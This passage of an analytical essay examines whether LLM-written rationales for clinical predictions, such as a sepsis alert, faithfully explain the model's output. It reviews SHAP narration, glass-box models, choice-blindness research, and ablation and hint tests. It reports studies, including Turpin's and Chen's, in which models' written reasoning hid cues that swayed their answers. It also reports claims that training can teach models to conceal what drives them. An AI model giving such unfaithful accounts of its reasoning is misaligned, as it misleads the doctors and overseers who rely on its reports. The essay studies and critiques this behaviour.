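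According to Zohny, reviewers who did not know who had written each plan found that 89% to 93% of AMIE's treatment recommendations for simulated patients followed guidelines over three visits, compared with 75% to 81% of primary care physicians' recommendations. The reviewers preferred AMIE's plan for themselves or their family in 42% of cases and the physician's in 8%, and had no preference in the rest. These results are good evidence about the quality of AMIE's plans, but they would be the same if AMIE had produced identical plans without showing its reasoning.

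Zohny also reports that versions of the underlying model that reason in writing hallucinated in 0.7% of cases, compared with more than 5% for versions that do not. This suggests that training a model to reason in writing improves its output, but not that any particular step accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

He concedes that the visible deliberation may be misleading, citing work by the AI company Anthropic in which reasoning models relied on cues they did not mention. He therefore thinks the guideline citations may deserve more weight than the step-by-step reasoning. That seems right, since a doctor can check a citation without knowing anything about the LLM. He adds that guidelines change and do not cover every case.

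A doctor on the ward can contest the claims a rationale makes. She can look up the lactate of 2.6 it mentions and read any guideline it cites. If the rationale uses the lactate as evidence of infection, she can object that lactate may also rise after major surgery. But she cannot object to a reason the text leaves out. If the LLM's rating depended mostly on the blood culture order and the rationale omitted it, she could find every statement sound and still give the alert too much weight. Zohny's proposal therefore protects her much better against bad reasons that are stated than against reasons that are omitted.

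### Putting another model's numbers into words

In the two proposals so far, the LLM makes the diagnosis. Hospitals also have many predictive models that produce only a number. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* notes that a chart of SHAP values informs a data scientist but is demanding for an anaesthetist who is putting a patient to sleep. A short paragraph would be easier to use.

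For the woman on the ward, software would put the largest SHAP contributions to her score into a prompt, usually with her actual values and some instructions. The LLM would then write something like: "The score is 41, against a ward average of 5. An order for blood cultures accounts for 17 of the extra points, fast breathing for 8 and raised lactate for 6." The LLM makes no prediction of its own, and anyone with the SHAP values can check each part of the text.

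Developers vary what goes into the prompt. *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns* describes a system that adds statistics on similar patients and typical ranges for each risk factor, so that the LLM can put a value in context. *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support* describes a stricter system, which gives the LLM only predicted probabilities and SHAP contributions and instructs it not to add diagnoses, treatment recommendations or causal inferences. The study reports that the resulting texts were consistent with the SHAP values.

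*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), a study of models that predict death in intensive care, prompts the LLM to write as an intensive care physician and to "explain exclusively based on the model-provided analysis below". But the same prompt contains a full table of the patient's values over 48 hours, so the LLM could easily cite a striking abnormality that hardly affected the prediction.

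Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, argue that most text-based explanations are still too much like lists. They recommend narratives instead, because a list of important inputs shows what influenced a prediction but not why the prediction occurred. Clinicians do seem to like explanations in their own terms. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) found that they accepted a system's advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with SHAP output or the result alone. But more acceptance is an improvement only if the advice is right. Asking for a "why" is also risky, because SHAP values don't describe causes, so any causal story in the narrative probably came from the LLM.

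### How narration goes wrong

The simplest failure is for a rationale to reverse the direction of a factor's effect. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a model that predicts loan defaults. For each applicant, they gave a small LLM the model's four most important factors, each marked as raising or lowering the risk, and asked for two or three sentences without jargon or numerals. In a case they audited, the LLM described three of the four factors as raising the applicant's risk when the figures it had received showed that they lowered it.

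This was one case with an LLM of only 2.7 billion parameters, and larger ones probably copy a plus or minus sign more reliably. But Pratama and Tseng also found problems that arise before the LLM writes anything, which a better LLM would not fix. SHAP and LIME largely agreed on which ten factors mattered most but not on their order. An applicant's income raised the predicted risk in about half of cases and lowered it in the other half, so general knowledge about income could not show how it affected a particular applicant. They conclude that developers must check the text after the LLM writes it instead of relying on a careful prompt. The anaesthesia review similarly recommends recording which SHAP value or reference entry each generated statement comes from.

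Simplification can also remove information. *MAINLE* (Serafim, Férrer Filho and colleagues, 2025) explains a black box by fitting a small decision tree to its behaviour around one case. One LLM turns the tree into detailed prose, and another simplifies the prose. In a study with 25 people, the average rating for simplicity rose from 2.8 to 4.4 out of 5 after the prose was simplified, while the rating for completeness fell from 3.4 to 3.1.

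In one of their examples, the simplified text added information as well as losing some. The detailed text classified a flower as *Iris virginica* because four measurements exceeded or matched certain values. The simplified version added that this combination is typical of the species, which was not part of the rule. Serafim and colleagues also point out that their final LLM has no information about the original model and treats it as a decision tree. They advise against using such LLM-based systems in safety-critical settings.

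An LLM can report every number correctly and still mislead. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts diabetes from blood glucose and recent carbohydrate intake. High glucose raises the predicted probability, but high carbohydrate intake lowers it because a large meal could also explain the glucose. SHAP therefore gives carbohydrates a negative contribution, which correctly describes the model. But an LLM that turned this into "a high carbohydrate intake is reducing this patient's risk of diabetes" would give false medical advice. Instructions against causal inferences, like those in the postoperative study, are meant to prevent this mistake, but ordinary verbs such as "reduces" and "drives" make it an easy one for both LLMs and readers.

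The problem is worse when the LLM receives no attributions. Zhu and colleagues found that in intensive care, explanations written from a patient's data and a predicted risk often miss the inputs that mattered most. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) found a similar problem in credit risk, where LLMs without attributions produced rankings of the important factors that only partly matched those derived from the predictive model.

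Some medical systems nevertheless work this way. In Petridis, Margaritis and colleagues' *Holistic AI in Medicine; improved performance and explainability* (2025), an LLM receives a prediction and documents from the patient's record, and uses the documents to explain the prediction. For one patient with a low predicted risk of death, the LLM wrote that "the model likely weighed the recent trend of pulmonary improvement" more heavily than the patient's heart disease. The word "likely" is accurate, because the LLM was guessing. Two annotators gave the mortality explanations average scores of 4.0 and 3.8 out of 5 for overall quality, and also rated their factual accuracy and citations. An explanation can score well on all of these without naming anything that affected the prediction.

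In *TT-XAI*, Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2025) use both LIME and an LLM to explain predictions of long hospital stays for patients with kidney stones. They test whether the LIME explanations are connected to the predictive model by deleting the highlighted words and measuring how far the prediction falls. The LLM writes its explanations from the discharge note and a list of keywords. Those explanations are scored for clarity and clinical relevance, but not for their connection to the model.

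### Narrating a model that people can read

Many of these problems come from describing a black box through an approximation. If the predictive model is itself interpretable, the LLM can base its rationale on the model directly. That could satisfy both sides of the dispute, since anyone could inspect the model, as Rudin wants, and busy doctors could still read a short written explanation.

Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues, in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, tried this in 2023 with a model of the risk of death from pneumonia. It is a generalized additive model, in which each input has its own graph and the prediction is a sum:

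log-odds of death = baseline + contribution of age + contribution of respiratory rate + …

The log-odds is the logarithm of the odds, and a short formula turns it into a probability. Each contribution can rise and fall in any pattern but depends on only one input, so a person can read the graphs one at a time. These graphs are exactly what the model computes, unlike SHAP values for a black box. The whole model was too long for GPT-4's prompt, so Lengerich and colleagues gave GPT-4 each graph separately as a list of ranges and values, asked it to summarize each one, and then asked it to combine the summaries into an overall account.

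GPT-4 correctly described how the predicted risk changes with age and breathing. It also flagged oddities that a developer would want to know about. One was negative albumin levels, which are impossible. Another was that the predicted risk falls when creatinine, a marker of kidney failure, is very high. GPT-4 suggested that patients with very high creatinine may receive more intensive care, or that the data contain too few of them.

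Other parts of GPT-4's account were less reliable. It described as surprising the fall in the risk of death as systolic blood pressure rises, although low blood pressure is a well-known danger sign in severe infection and one of the three items in qSOFA. When asked for the average risk for an 82-year-old, it found the right contribution for age, 0.29, then converted that number alone into a probability and reported a 57.2% chance of death. Lengerich and colleagues call this answer correct, but it appears to leave out the baseline risk. The same calculation would produce a 50% chance of death for someone whose age contributed nothing. If the baseline risk were 10%, the answer for the 82-year-old would be about 13%.

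Even when the researchers had not given it a model, the older GPT-3.5 described five surprising findings, including lower mortality among smokers. GPT-4 replied that it had no graphs to interpret.

The LLMs in this study are more than three years old, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes. The 57.2% figure is still instructive because a reader can show it is wrong with only the published graph, the baseline and a calculator, whereas a similar mistake about a black box could go unnoticed indefinitely.

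Software can do some of this checking. Imrie, Rauba and van der Schaar (2023), in *Redefining Digital Health Interfaces with Large Language Models*, connected GPT-4 to QRISK3, the score that British doctors use to estimate a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. When a doctor asks for a patient's risk, GPT-4 runs the calculator instead of estimating the answer. If the doctor asks what the risk would be for a younger patient, it runs the calculator again with a different age. It takes treatment advice from the NICE guideline. A "source" button shows which tool GPT-4 used and what it entered, so a doctor can trace a number to where it came from. Imrie and colleagues illustrate the system with sample conversations but do not measure how often it makes mistakes.

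Additive models have mostly used tables of measurements. *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text* (2025) extends them to clinical notes by adding up contributions from separate parts of the patient's text, and tests this approach on three clinical prediction tasks. A reader can see how much each part added to the prediction, though an LLM still computes each contribution in a way nobody can follow.

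### In defence of approximate explanations

Hatherley and colleagues give the most developed philosophical defence of explanations that do not reproduce a model's computation. They argue that opacity is not a single problem with a single solution, and that an explanation can be useful even if the model remains opaque. They discuss saliency maps, LIME and SHAP rather than LLM text, but proponents of written rationales could use much of the same argument.

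Hatherley and colleagues first argue that post hoc explanations can give doctors a functional understanding of a model, meaning some grasp of how its output depends on its inputs. Scientists learn a great deal from idealized models that are literally false, and doctors may learn from approximate explanations in the same way. They cite a study in which such explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. A doctor who can predict this can better judge how much weight an output deserves.

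Explanations can also make doctors and models more accurate together. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which radiologists who worked with a model and its saliency maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions than the model alone. The maps made the radiologists more likely to follow the model's correct predictions and overrule its wrong ones. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that other studies found no benefit or an increase in automation bias, and call for research into when explanations help.

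Finally, they argue that an explanation can help a doctor justify a decision even if it does not prove the model right. She can combine it with the model's track record, its known weaknesses, and information about who designed it and how they guarded against bias.

They use an example to show that a good justification need not be the actual reason for a decision. A manager rejects a proposal because he fears for his own role, but blames the budget. If there really is no money, that is a good reason to reject the proposal. But they also note that the manager will still say no if money becomes available, so his colleagues cannot rely on the stated reason to predict what he will do next.

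An unfaithful rationale has the same weakness. If the woman's breathing slows to normal, a doctor who trusts the rationale will expect the alert to clear. In the invented case the alert would clear, because the score would fall to 29. If the model had depended almost entirely on the culture order, the alert would remain, and the rationale would have misled the doctor about the model, even though it had given sound grounds for suspecting sepsis an hour earlier.

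This limits how much of the defence carries over to LLMs. SHAP and LIME repeatedly run the model on altered inputs, so their output has at least some connection to its behaviour. An LLM that puts SHAP values into words keeps that connection if it copies them accurately. A freely written rationale has no such link built in, and researchers have to measure whether it gives a doctor any functional understanding. A result for radiologists looking at highlighted X-rays is little guide to the effect of a fluent paragraph. The argument from justification carries over more easily, because a doctor can check reasons about the patient for herself.

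### What each proposal needs to be true

A chain of thought counts as a record only if the answer depends on the written steps and the steps include everything that strongly affected it. Researchers test this by removing information that the LLM cites or by planting hints in the prompt. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) altered the inputs to three widely used commercial LLMs on medical questions. Using the text just to catch wrong answers, as Savage and colleagues' figures would allow, requires only that wrong answers come with visibly worse reasoning and that doctors notice this when they do not already know the diagnosis.

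Zohny's proposal can work even if some of the reasoning is post hoc. The facts and citations in the text must be accurate, and doctors must have the time and knowledge to check them. The text must also include the important influences on the recommendation often enough that a doctor who has checked all of it won't badly misjudge how much the recommendation is worth.

Narration depends on the attributions describing the predictive model well, and on the LLM reporting their direction and size without turning them into claims about what is causing the patient's illness. If the predictive model is interpretable, the attributions are exact, and software can check much of the LLM's reporting by comparing the text with the numbers. Of the three proposals, narration requires the least trust in the LLM. It is also the narrowest, because it works only where a separate model makes the prediction, which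 rules out open-ended diagnosis by systems such as AMIE or MAI-DxO.

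## Whether an explanation must describe how the answer was reached

Supporters of written rationales call them explanations, but some critics argue that an explanation of a model's output has to describe how the model arrived at it. They consider a text that does not do this only a rationale, however sensible. Others reply that an explanation is whatever helps the reader understand, question or act on the output. The dispute is partly about vocabulary, but a hospital that accepts a rationale as an explanation may see no reason to find out how the model reached its answer.

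### The strict view

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) state the strict view most fully in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a position paper that first appeared in 2025. They define an explanation as an account of why and how a model produced a particular output.

Suppose an LLM reads the record of the woman on the ward and writes a chain of thought that ends in "high risk of sepsis". Barez and colleagues set four conditions for calling this text a faithful explanation. Each step must matter, so replacing "her lactate is raised" with "her lactate is normal" must change the answer. The answer must depend on the written reasoning and not on something unstated, such as the blood culture order. The text must mention every factor that critically affects the answer. Finally, the reasoning must be sound by the standards of logic and of the field.

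Barez and colleagues accept a simplified account that gets the important causes right, even if it does not report every internal calculation. Hatherley and colleagues defend approximate explanations on similar grounds, so the two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest.

The soundness condition fits badly with the other three, because a model can reason badly, and an accurate account of bad reasoning will be unsound. Barez and colleagues admit this and say that soundness is not a strict requirement, but they also call all four conditions jointly necessary. The 2025 version built correct procedure into the definition of faithfulness. It seems better to drop the soundness condition. For example, "The score is high mainly because someone has ordered blood cultures" is a faithful account of the woman's score, even though it is a poor argument that she has sepsis.

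It is harder to say how complete a rationale must be. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that critics mistake incompleteness for unfaithfulness. An LLM's computation runs in many parts at once, so any step-by-step narrative has to compress it. That is a fair defence of some omissions. A rationale could leave out the woman's age for brevity, since it added only 3 points to her score, but one that leaves out the culture order, which added 17, omits the main cause. Barez and colleagues give no figure for how large a factor must be before a rationale has to mention it, so cases between these two will be open to argument.

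It is also not enough for a text to vary with what happens inside the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that a description can contain enough information to identify a model's internal state and still be wrong about what that state does. Suppose a rationale mentions "fever" exactly when a culture order has raised the score. A reader who knew this could tell from the text that the culture order had raised the score, but the text would still give the wrong reason.

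Barez and colleagues also tried to measure how often researchers treat a chain of thought as an explanation. They collected 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that mention the technique in their abstracts, and had GPT-4o sort excerpts by the strength of their claims. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or the safety argument relied on the chain of thought being an accurate account of the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers (40%). With so few medical papers, the true rate could plausibly be between about 26% and 56%, so the rate in medicine may be only slightly higher than in other fields.

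They recommend testing chains of thought before making claims about interpretability, and reporting the results with those claims. They do not want anyone to stop using chains of thought.

### Could an outsider have written it?

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, offers a way to tell an explanation from a rationale. His subject is human decisions. Researchers use LLMs to predict, for example, which of two gambles a person will take, and to give reasons for the choice. Wang separates three claims that people might make for such a system, and each needs its own evidence. His scheme carries over to clinical models if the model's output takes the place of the person's decision:

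| Claim | For the sepsis alert | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The scores separate patients with sepsis from the rest | Accuracy on new patients |
| Rationale generation | The text gives sensible reasons for the alert | Doctors' ratings of the text |
| Explanation | The text identifies what raised the score to 41 | Tests that connect the text to the model's workings |

An accurate model and a fluent writer can together satisfy the first two rows even if nothing connects them. For the third row, Wang wants evidence that the account succeeds where a weaker one would fail, such as an account from a narrator that knows the outcome but not how it came about.

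A narrator given the woman's record and the words "high risk of sepsis", but no access to the model, could easily write almost the same rationale as the one that came with the alert. The quality of that rationale is therefore no evidence that it explains the alert. A narrator given only the label could list the textbook signs of sepsis but not her actual values. Including those values shows that the writer had read her record, but not that it knew anything about the model. Zhu and colleagues' small LLM was in much the same position when it explained predictions of death in intensive care.

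The sentence about the culture order is different. A narrator without access to the model would be unlikely to write it, because a culture order is a poor medical reason to suspect sepsis. If rerunning the model without the order lowered the score, as the sentence implies, there would be some reason to count the text as an explanation.

Wang also suggests swapping the outcome. If the narrator is told that the woman is at low risk, it can write that she is awake and lucid, and that a mild fever and a slightly raised lactate are common after major surgery. If the two texts are equally convincing, neither helps a doctor decide which label is right. The swap therefore tests for the problem with Lim and colleagues' hired rhetorician.

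A text that fails these tests may still be true. If the alert had come from qSOFA, the narrator would have been right about breathing and blood pressure, because that score happens to use what a doctor would look at. But under Wang's rule, a system should get credit only for the strongest claim that the evidence supports, so even a correct account of the model counts as a guess until someone checks it against the model.

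He also wants researchers to state exactly what they are explaining. People who turn down a gamble may dislike losses in particular or risk in general, and a rationale that mentions both cannot be wrong about either. To separate the two, a researcher can present the same gamble as a gain or as a loss and see whether the choice changes. "The LLM explains the sepsis alert" is similarly vague. The thing explained could be this woman's score, how the model treats patients in general, or her illness, which is what the rationale on the ward is mostly about.

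### Judging a rationale by its use

Wang describes a rival, pragmatic view that a rationale counts as an explanation if it helps a user understand, contest or act on a decision. Zohny's defence of reasons that a doctor can contest is a medical version of this view. Wang does not object to it, as long as nobody treats a rationale's usefulness as evidence about how the decision was reached.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, take a middle position. They consider LLMs' explanations of their own answers highly plausible and potentially very useful, but doubt that they faithfully describe how the answers were reached. One reason is that an LLM generates its explanation in the same way as its answer, without access to information about how it produced the answer. They propose that people treat these explanations as arguments to evaluate. In medicine,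 an LLM could set out the evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Several LLMs could also argue for different views, and a person could judge between them.

But they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and that usefulness complements faithfulness without replacing it. This seems inconsistent at first, because if a text is valuable for its arguments rather than for revealing how the model reached its conclusion, it is not obvious why it needs to be faithful.

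The two statements fit together if they apply to different uses. If an LLM sets out the case for sepsis and the case for ordinary recovery from surgery without giving a verdict, the doctor can check each point against the record and the patient, and there is no recommendation for the text to misrepresent. If the same text accompanies a score of 41, the doctor will probably use it to judge how seriously to take the score, so it must accurately describe how the score was reached. Herrewijnen and colleagues do not make this distinction, and their opinion paper reports no experiments. Still, it suggests that a hospital that cannot establish that explanations are faithful could ask for arguments without a recommendation.

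Barez and colleagues consider a harder case, in which an LLM reaches the right diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data and then explains it with textbook medicine. They accept that the explanation has value because it helps the doctor understand and verify the diagnosis, but they worry about systematic errors. A later patient may resemble the same training cases but have a different disease, and the LLM could then give the wrong diagnosis with an equally conventional explanation.

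Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, goes further than Herrewijnen and colleagues by defending "sound confabulation", a justification that is coherent and ethically well reasoned but may not reflect what caused the decision. He writes about LLMs that make moral decisions, and his main example is a self-driving public bus. If the bus's brakes fail and it swerves towards two people instead of five, it might report afterwards that it prioritized minimizing casualties. Brophy considers this report legitimate even if the bus's internal process was nothing like that, because the public can assess the reason given.

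He also expects these reports to help developers find and correct faults, which is much more doubtful. If the bus had really swerved because of a shadow on the road, a report about casualties would lead its engineers to look for the fault in the wrong part of the system. Sound confabulation can show that a decision was defensible, but developers need to know what caused the decision to correct a fault.

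### Do doctors know their own reasons?

Brophy supports his position by noting, as Zohny does, that people's accounts of their own reasoning are often post hoc too. He argues that an LLM that makes up a coherent reason after the event is not necessarily doing anything different in kind from what people do.

There is good evidence that people sometimes misreport their reasons. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson presented the classic evidence in 1977. In one of their studies, passers-by in a shop judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave the pair's position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

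Later experiments tested whether people would explain choices they had never made. In-Mind's *It's your choice!* describes how four Swedish researchers showed people pairs of women's faces in 2005 and asked which was more attractive. The researchers then showed them the chosen face and asked why they had chosen it, but in three of 15 rounds they secretly showed the rejected face instead. Participants reported only 13% of these swaps, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025). In most of the other cases they gave reasons for preferring a face they had turned down, an effect known as choice blindness.

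*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that people's explanations of real and swapped choices did not differ significantly on measures such as certainty, specificity, emotionality and complexity. This is close to Wang's test, except that people gave the explanations. When they believed or accepted that they had chosen a face, they could explain a choice they had never made about as well as one they had made.

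*Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* describes another experiment, in which people watched films of mock crimes, picked the culprit from a line-up, and then had to justify identifying somebody else. It reports that more than 70% of participants typically miss a swap. But the rate depends on the task. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had 88 people rate faces on a 10-point scale and later changed three of the ratings by three points each. Participants missed about 41% of the changes.

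Grassi and colleagues doubt that people are as blind to their choices as these figures suggest. They ran two computer versions of the experiment, with 41 and 23 participants, and measured the participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened after swaps whether or not the participant reported them, and participants later admitted noticing some swaps they had not mentioned. Even if people notice more swaps than they report, their stated reasons are no more reliable, because someone who notices a swap and explains the choice anyway is knowingly inventing the explanation.

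None of these experiments asked doctors to explain a diagnosis, and most of the choices had no consequences for the people who made them. Researchers have studied a related problem, whether family doctors interpret each new finding as support for the diagnosis they already favour. A doctor who does this may sincerely believe that a late test result persuaded her when she had already made up her mind. It is reasonable to assume that doctors sometimes misreport their reasons, but the experiments with stockings and faces don't show how often.

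Even if doctors' explanations were often unfaithful too, that would be a reason to trust them less and would do little to support LLM rationales. Wang adds that psychologists treat people's accounts of their decisions as data that need careful interpretation, not as direct access to causes. By the same standard, LLM rationales would need to be tested.

### What stands behind a doctor's reasons

The comparison also leaves out the circumstances in which doctors give reasons, which Barez and colleagues say differ from those of LLMs in three ways. In critical fields, people can check someone's account against other evidence, such as official documents and licences, while users often accept an LLM's text without checking it. Training can lead an LLM to hide what drives its behaviour, whereas people do not normally learn to keep their real thoughts apart from what they say. Developers are also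 free to inspect a model's internal activity, while nobody may inspect a doctor's brain to check her account.

The second difference is not clear-cut. Doctors learn to write notes that colleagues and courts will find defensible, so some of their training also rewards presentable reasons. But a trainee's supervisors also see her examine and treat patients, and can notice when her conduct does not match her notes. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that developers optimize LLMs to give coherent and helpful responses, which makes their explanations more convincing whether or not they are faithful. The third difference is partly a hope, since Barez and colleagues concede that detailed inspection methods are resource-intensive and often scale poorly.

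Doctors and LLMs also differ in responsibility. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, argues that clinicians remain responsible for the evidence they use and must be able to justify their judgments. A doctor who writes a false reason in a patient's notes may have to answer for it, but an LLM cannot, and Brophy expects developers, trainers, regulators and users to share responsibility for such systems. The threat of blame gives a doctor a motive for accuracy that an LLM lacks, though it also gives her a motive to invent a better reason after a mistake.

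Follow-up questions also work differently for doctors and LLMs. If a colleague asks a doctor whether she would still be worried if the lactate were normal, her answer may be wrong, but it draws on the same knowledge and experience that she would use with such a patient. If someone asks an LLM the same question, it writes another piece of text, and Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that LLMs tend to agree with their users. It is better to change the lactate in the record, run the LLM again from the start, and see whether its answer changes. A hospital can repeat this test a hundred times with an LLM, but a doctor cannot forget a patient and make the diagnosis afresh. A hospital can therefore test an LLM's stated reasons far more thoroughly than a doctor's.

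A person's stated reason may also influence what she does later. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people in choice blindness experiments may come to prefer the option they originally rejected. Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* reports a larger effect from a study during a Swedish election campaign. Researchers secretly reversed people's answers to a political survey and asked them to explain the altered answers. Ninety-two percent of participants accepted and endorsed the altered answers, and almost half were then willing to consider changing their vote, while polls had put the share of swing voters at about 10%. Sagana and colleagues' participants, however, later adopted the altered rating in only 3% of cases.

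A reason that was false when a person gave it can become true of her later decisions. A doctor who tells her team that she always worries about a lactate above 2 after surgery may start to act accordingly, and her colleagues will notice if she does not. Writing the same sentence does not change an LLM's parameters. The sentence can affect later answers in the same conversation, because it becomes part of the input. But unless the software stores it, it will have no effect on answers about the next patient, and the staff cannot assume that the LLM will apply the same rule to that patient.

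### Explaining an output and justifying it

A doctor might ask three questions about an alert: what produced it, how it would change if the patient were different, and why anyone should believe it. Barez and colleagues address the first. A text that met their conditions would also help with the second, since a reader who knows all the important causes can predict what happens when one of them changes. Wang asks people to say which question they are answering, and much of the evidence he recommends comes from changing something and observing the result. Brophy and Zohny mainly answer the third question, as do Herrewijnen and colleagues when they treat rationales as arguments.

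Some of the disagreement is therefore only about words. The rationale on the ward gives good grounds for suspecting sepsis but a poor account of how the model reached its score. Barez et al. and Herrewijnen et al. could agree on every fact about it and still differ on whether to call it a rationale or an explanation for the doctor's purposes.

Holm's argument shows how easily the questions can be confused. He argues that a clinician needs an explanation of why a black-box model produced its output, at least when she and the patient decide together. In an example he discusses, a model recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. The clinician knows that the model is accurate, but she cannot tell the patient why this treatment is likely to work better than the alternatives. Holm concludes that validation is not enough. But the patient lacks a medical reason for the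 operation, and the clinician might find one in a trial or a guideline without learning anything about the model. The example therefore supports the need for a justification more strongly than the need for an account of how the model works. Holm also notes that the decision depends on what the patient values, which no account of the model can settle.

The disagreement is about whether a doctor can answer the third question without the first. Often she cannot answer it fully, because the strength of an output as evidence depends on how it was produced. Suppose the doctor on the ward puts the chance of sepsis at 30% before she sees the alert. If the alert is three times as likely to go off for similar patients with sepsis as for those without it, her estimate should rise to 56%. But if it went off mainly because she had ordered blood cultures, it would have gone off for nearly all such patients,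 with or without sepsis, and her estimate should stay close to 30%. The rationale about breathing, blood pressure and lactate repeats reasons she had already taken into account and gives her no way to tell which of the two happened.

A rationale that misdescribes the model is likely to do the most harm when a doctor has no other way to check the output, as with the kidney injury forecasts that Grote describes. It can mislead her about how far to trust the forecast, even if every medical statement in it is true.

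## Testing whether the stated reasons drove the answer

Suppose an LLM rates a patient as at high risk of sepsis and cites her fast breathing, low blood pressure and raised lactate. Nobody can tell from the text alone whether those findings produced the rating. Researchers can sometimes find out by changing the record and running the LLM again, and most of the evidence on clinical rationales comes from two such tests. An ablation test removes something the rationale cites, while a hint test adds something to the record and checks whether the rationale mentions it.

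### The two tests, step by step

In an ablation test, a researcher gives the LLM the woman's full record and saves the answer and the reasons. He deletes one cited finding, such as the lactate result, and runs the LLM again from the start. If the answer changes, he counts the lactate result as a reason that mattered. He then restores it and repeats the test with the next finding. Researchers usually report the share of cited findings whose removal changed the answer.

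In a hint test, a tester first runs the LLM on the ordinary record, then adds a sentence such as "The surgeon thinks this is a normal recovery" and runs it again. If the rating switches to low risk, the added sentence probably caused the switch, because the rest of the record is the same. A rationale that mentions only the patient's mild fever and clear head has then left out the main cause of the answer.

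An ablation test can therefore suggest that a stated reason did not affect the answer, while a hint test can suggest that the answer was influenced by something the rationale left out. The blood culture order in the woman's record is like a naturally occurring hint because it shows what a doctor already suspects.

Turpin and colleagues published the best-known early hint test in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's group rearranged the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as option B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that option even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The written reasoning never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues put suggested answers into the prompts of newer models that reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25% of the time and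 DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) kept each question the same and edited the model's reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes, rewording it or replacing it with dots. The reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. On seven of eight sets of questions, a model with 13 billion parameters relied on its reasoning more than one with 175 billion did, perhaps because the larger model could already answer without it. Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they could not check their tests because they had no independent way to know how the model really reasoned.

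### Removing what the rationale cites

Afolabi and colleagues ran both kinds of test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, using 100 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, and quoted the words in the question that supported each step. The researchers blacked out one quotation at a time and reran the question.

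Only 10% to 12% of the removals changed the answer. The models had initially answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly, and accuracy fell by 2 percentage points for ChatGPT, 5 for Gemini and 8 for Claude. (The main text gives 1 point for Claude, but the detailed results support 8.)

Removing cited steps corrected a wrong first answer 14% to 31% of the time, but made a right one wrong only 5% to 11% of the time. Afolabi and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the answers were often not really based on the cited steps. But each model had only 8 to 14 wrong first answers. Because right answers were far more common, removing steps still did more harm than good on average. Per 100 questions, it made about 5 of ChatGPT's right answers wrong and corrected 2 or 3 wrong ones. For the other two models, it made 8 to 10 right answers wrong and corrected about 2.

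Simply rerunning the model may also correct a wrong first answer. If a model gets a question right in eight runs out of ten but gets it wrong the first time, a rerun will usually give the right answer, whichever words are missing.

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, put 150 MedQA questions to six LLMs, including two built for medicine. They asked each model for an answer and the main clinical concepts behind it, then removed the concepts from the question one at a time. Their Causal Faithfulness Score is:

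score = |{c ∈ C : A(q without c) ≠ A(q)}| / |C|

Here *q* is the question, *C* is the set of cited concepts and *A* is the model's answer. The score is the share of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer.

One question describes a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother had been exposed to lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o-mini predicted a low level of parathyroid hormone and cited five concepts: abnormal physical features, heart defects, the mother's substance use, DiGeorge syndrome (a genetic condition that can cause such defects) and hypoparathyroidism. Removing heart defects, DiGeorge syndrome or hypoparathyroidism changed the answer, but removing either of the other two concepts did not, so the score was 3/5, or 0.60.

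Bolla and colleagues report that, across all models and questions, only 23.3% of cited concepts passed this test, although the scores in their tables average 25%. The rate was 19% for symptoms and 32% for anatomical findings.

The newborn example has a problem, however, because the published summary of the case mentions neither DiGeorge syndrome nor hypoparathyroidism. GPT-4o-mini inferred both from the findings, and hypoparathyroidism is practically another name for the answer it chose. Deleting a concept that a text never mentions leaves the text unchanged, so something else must have changed the answer in those two runs. It may have been chance, or the researchers may have altered the answer option itself. Of the three concepts in the summary, only the heart defects passed.

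Bolla and colleagues also found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. They warn that agreement on answers does not mean the models corroborate each other. But when one model answered the same question repeatedly, its lists of concepts overlapped just as little, by 3% to 14% on average. The measure may be counting different wordings of one finding as different concepts.

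### When the answer ought to stay the same
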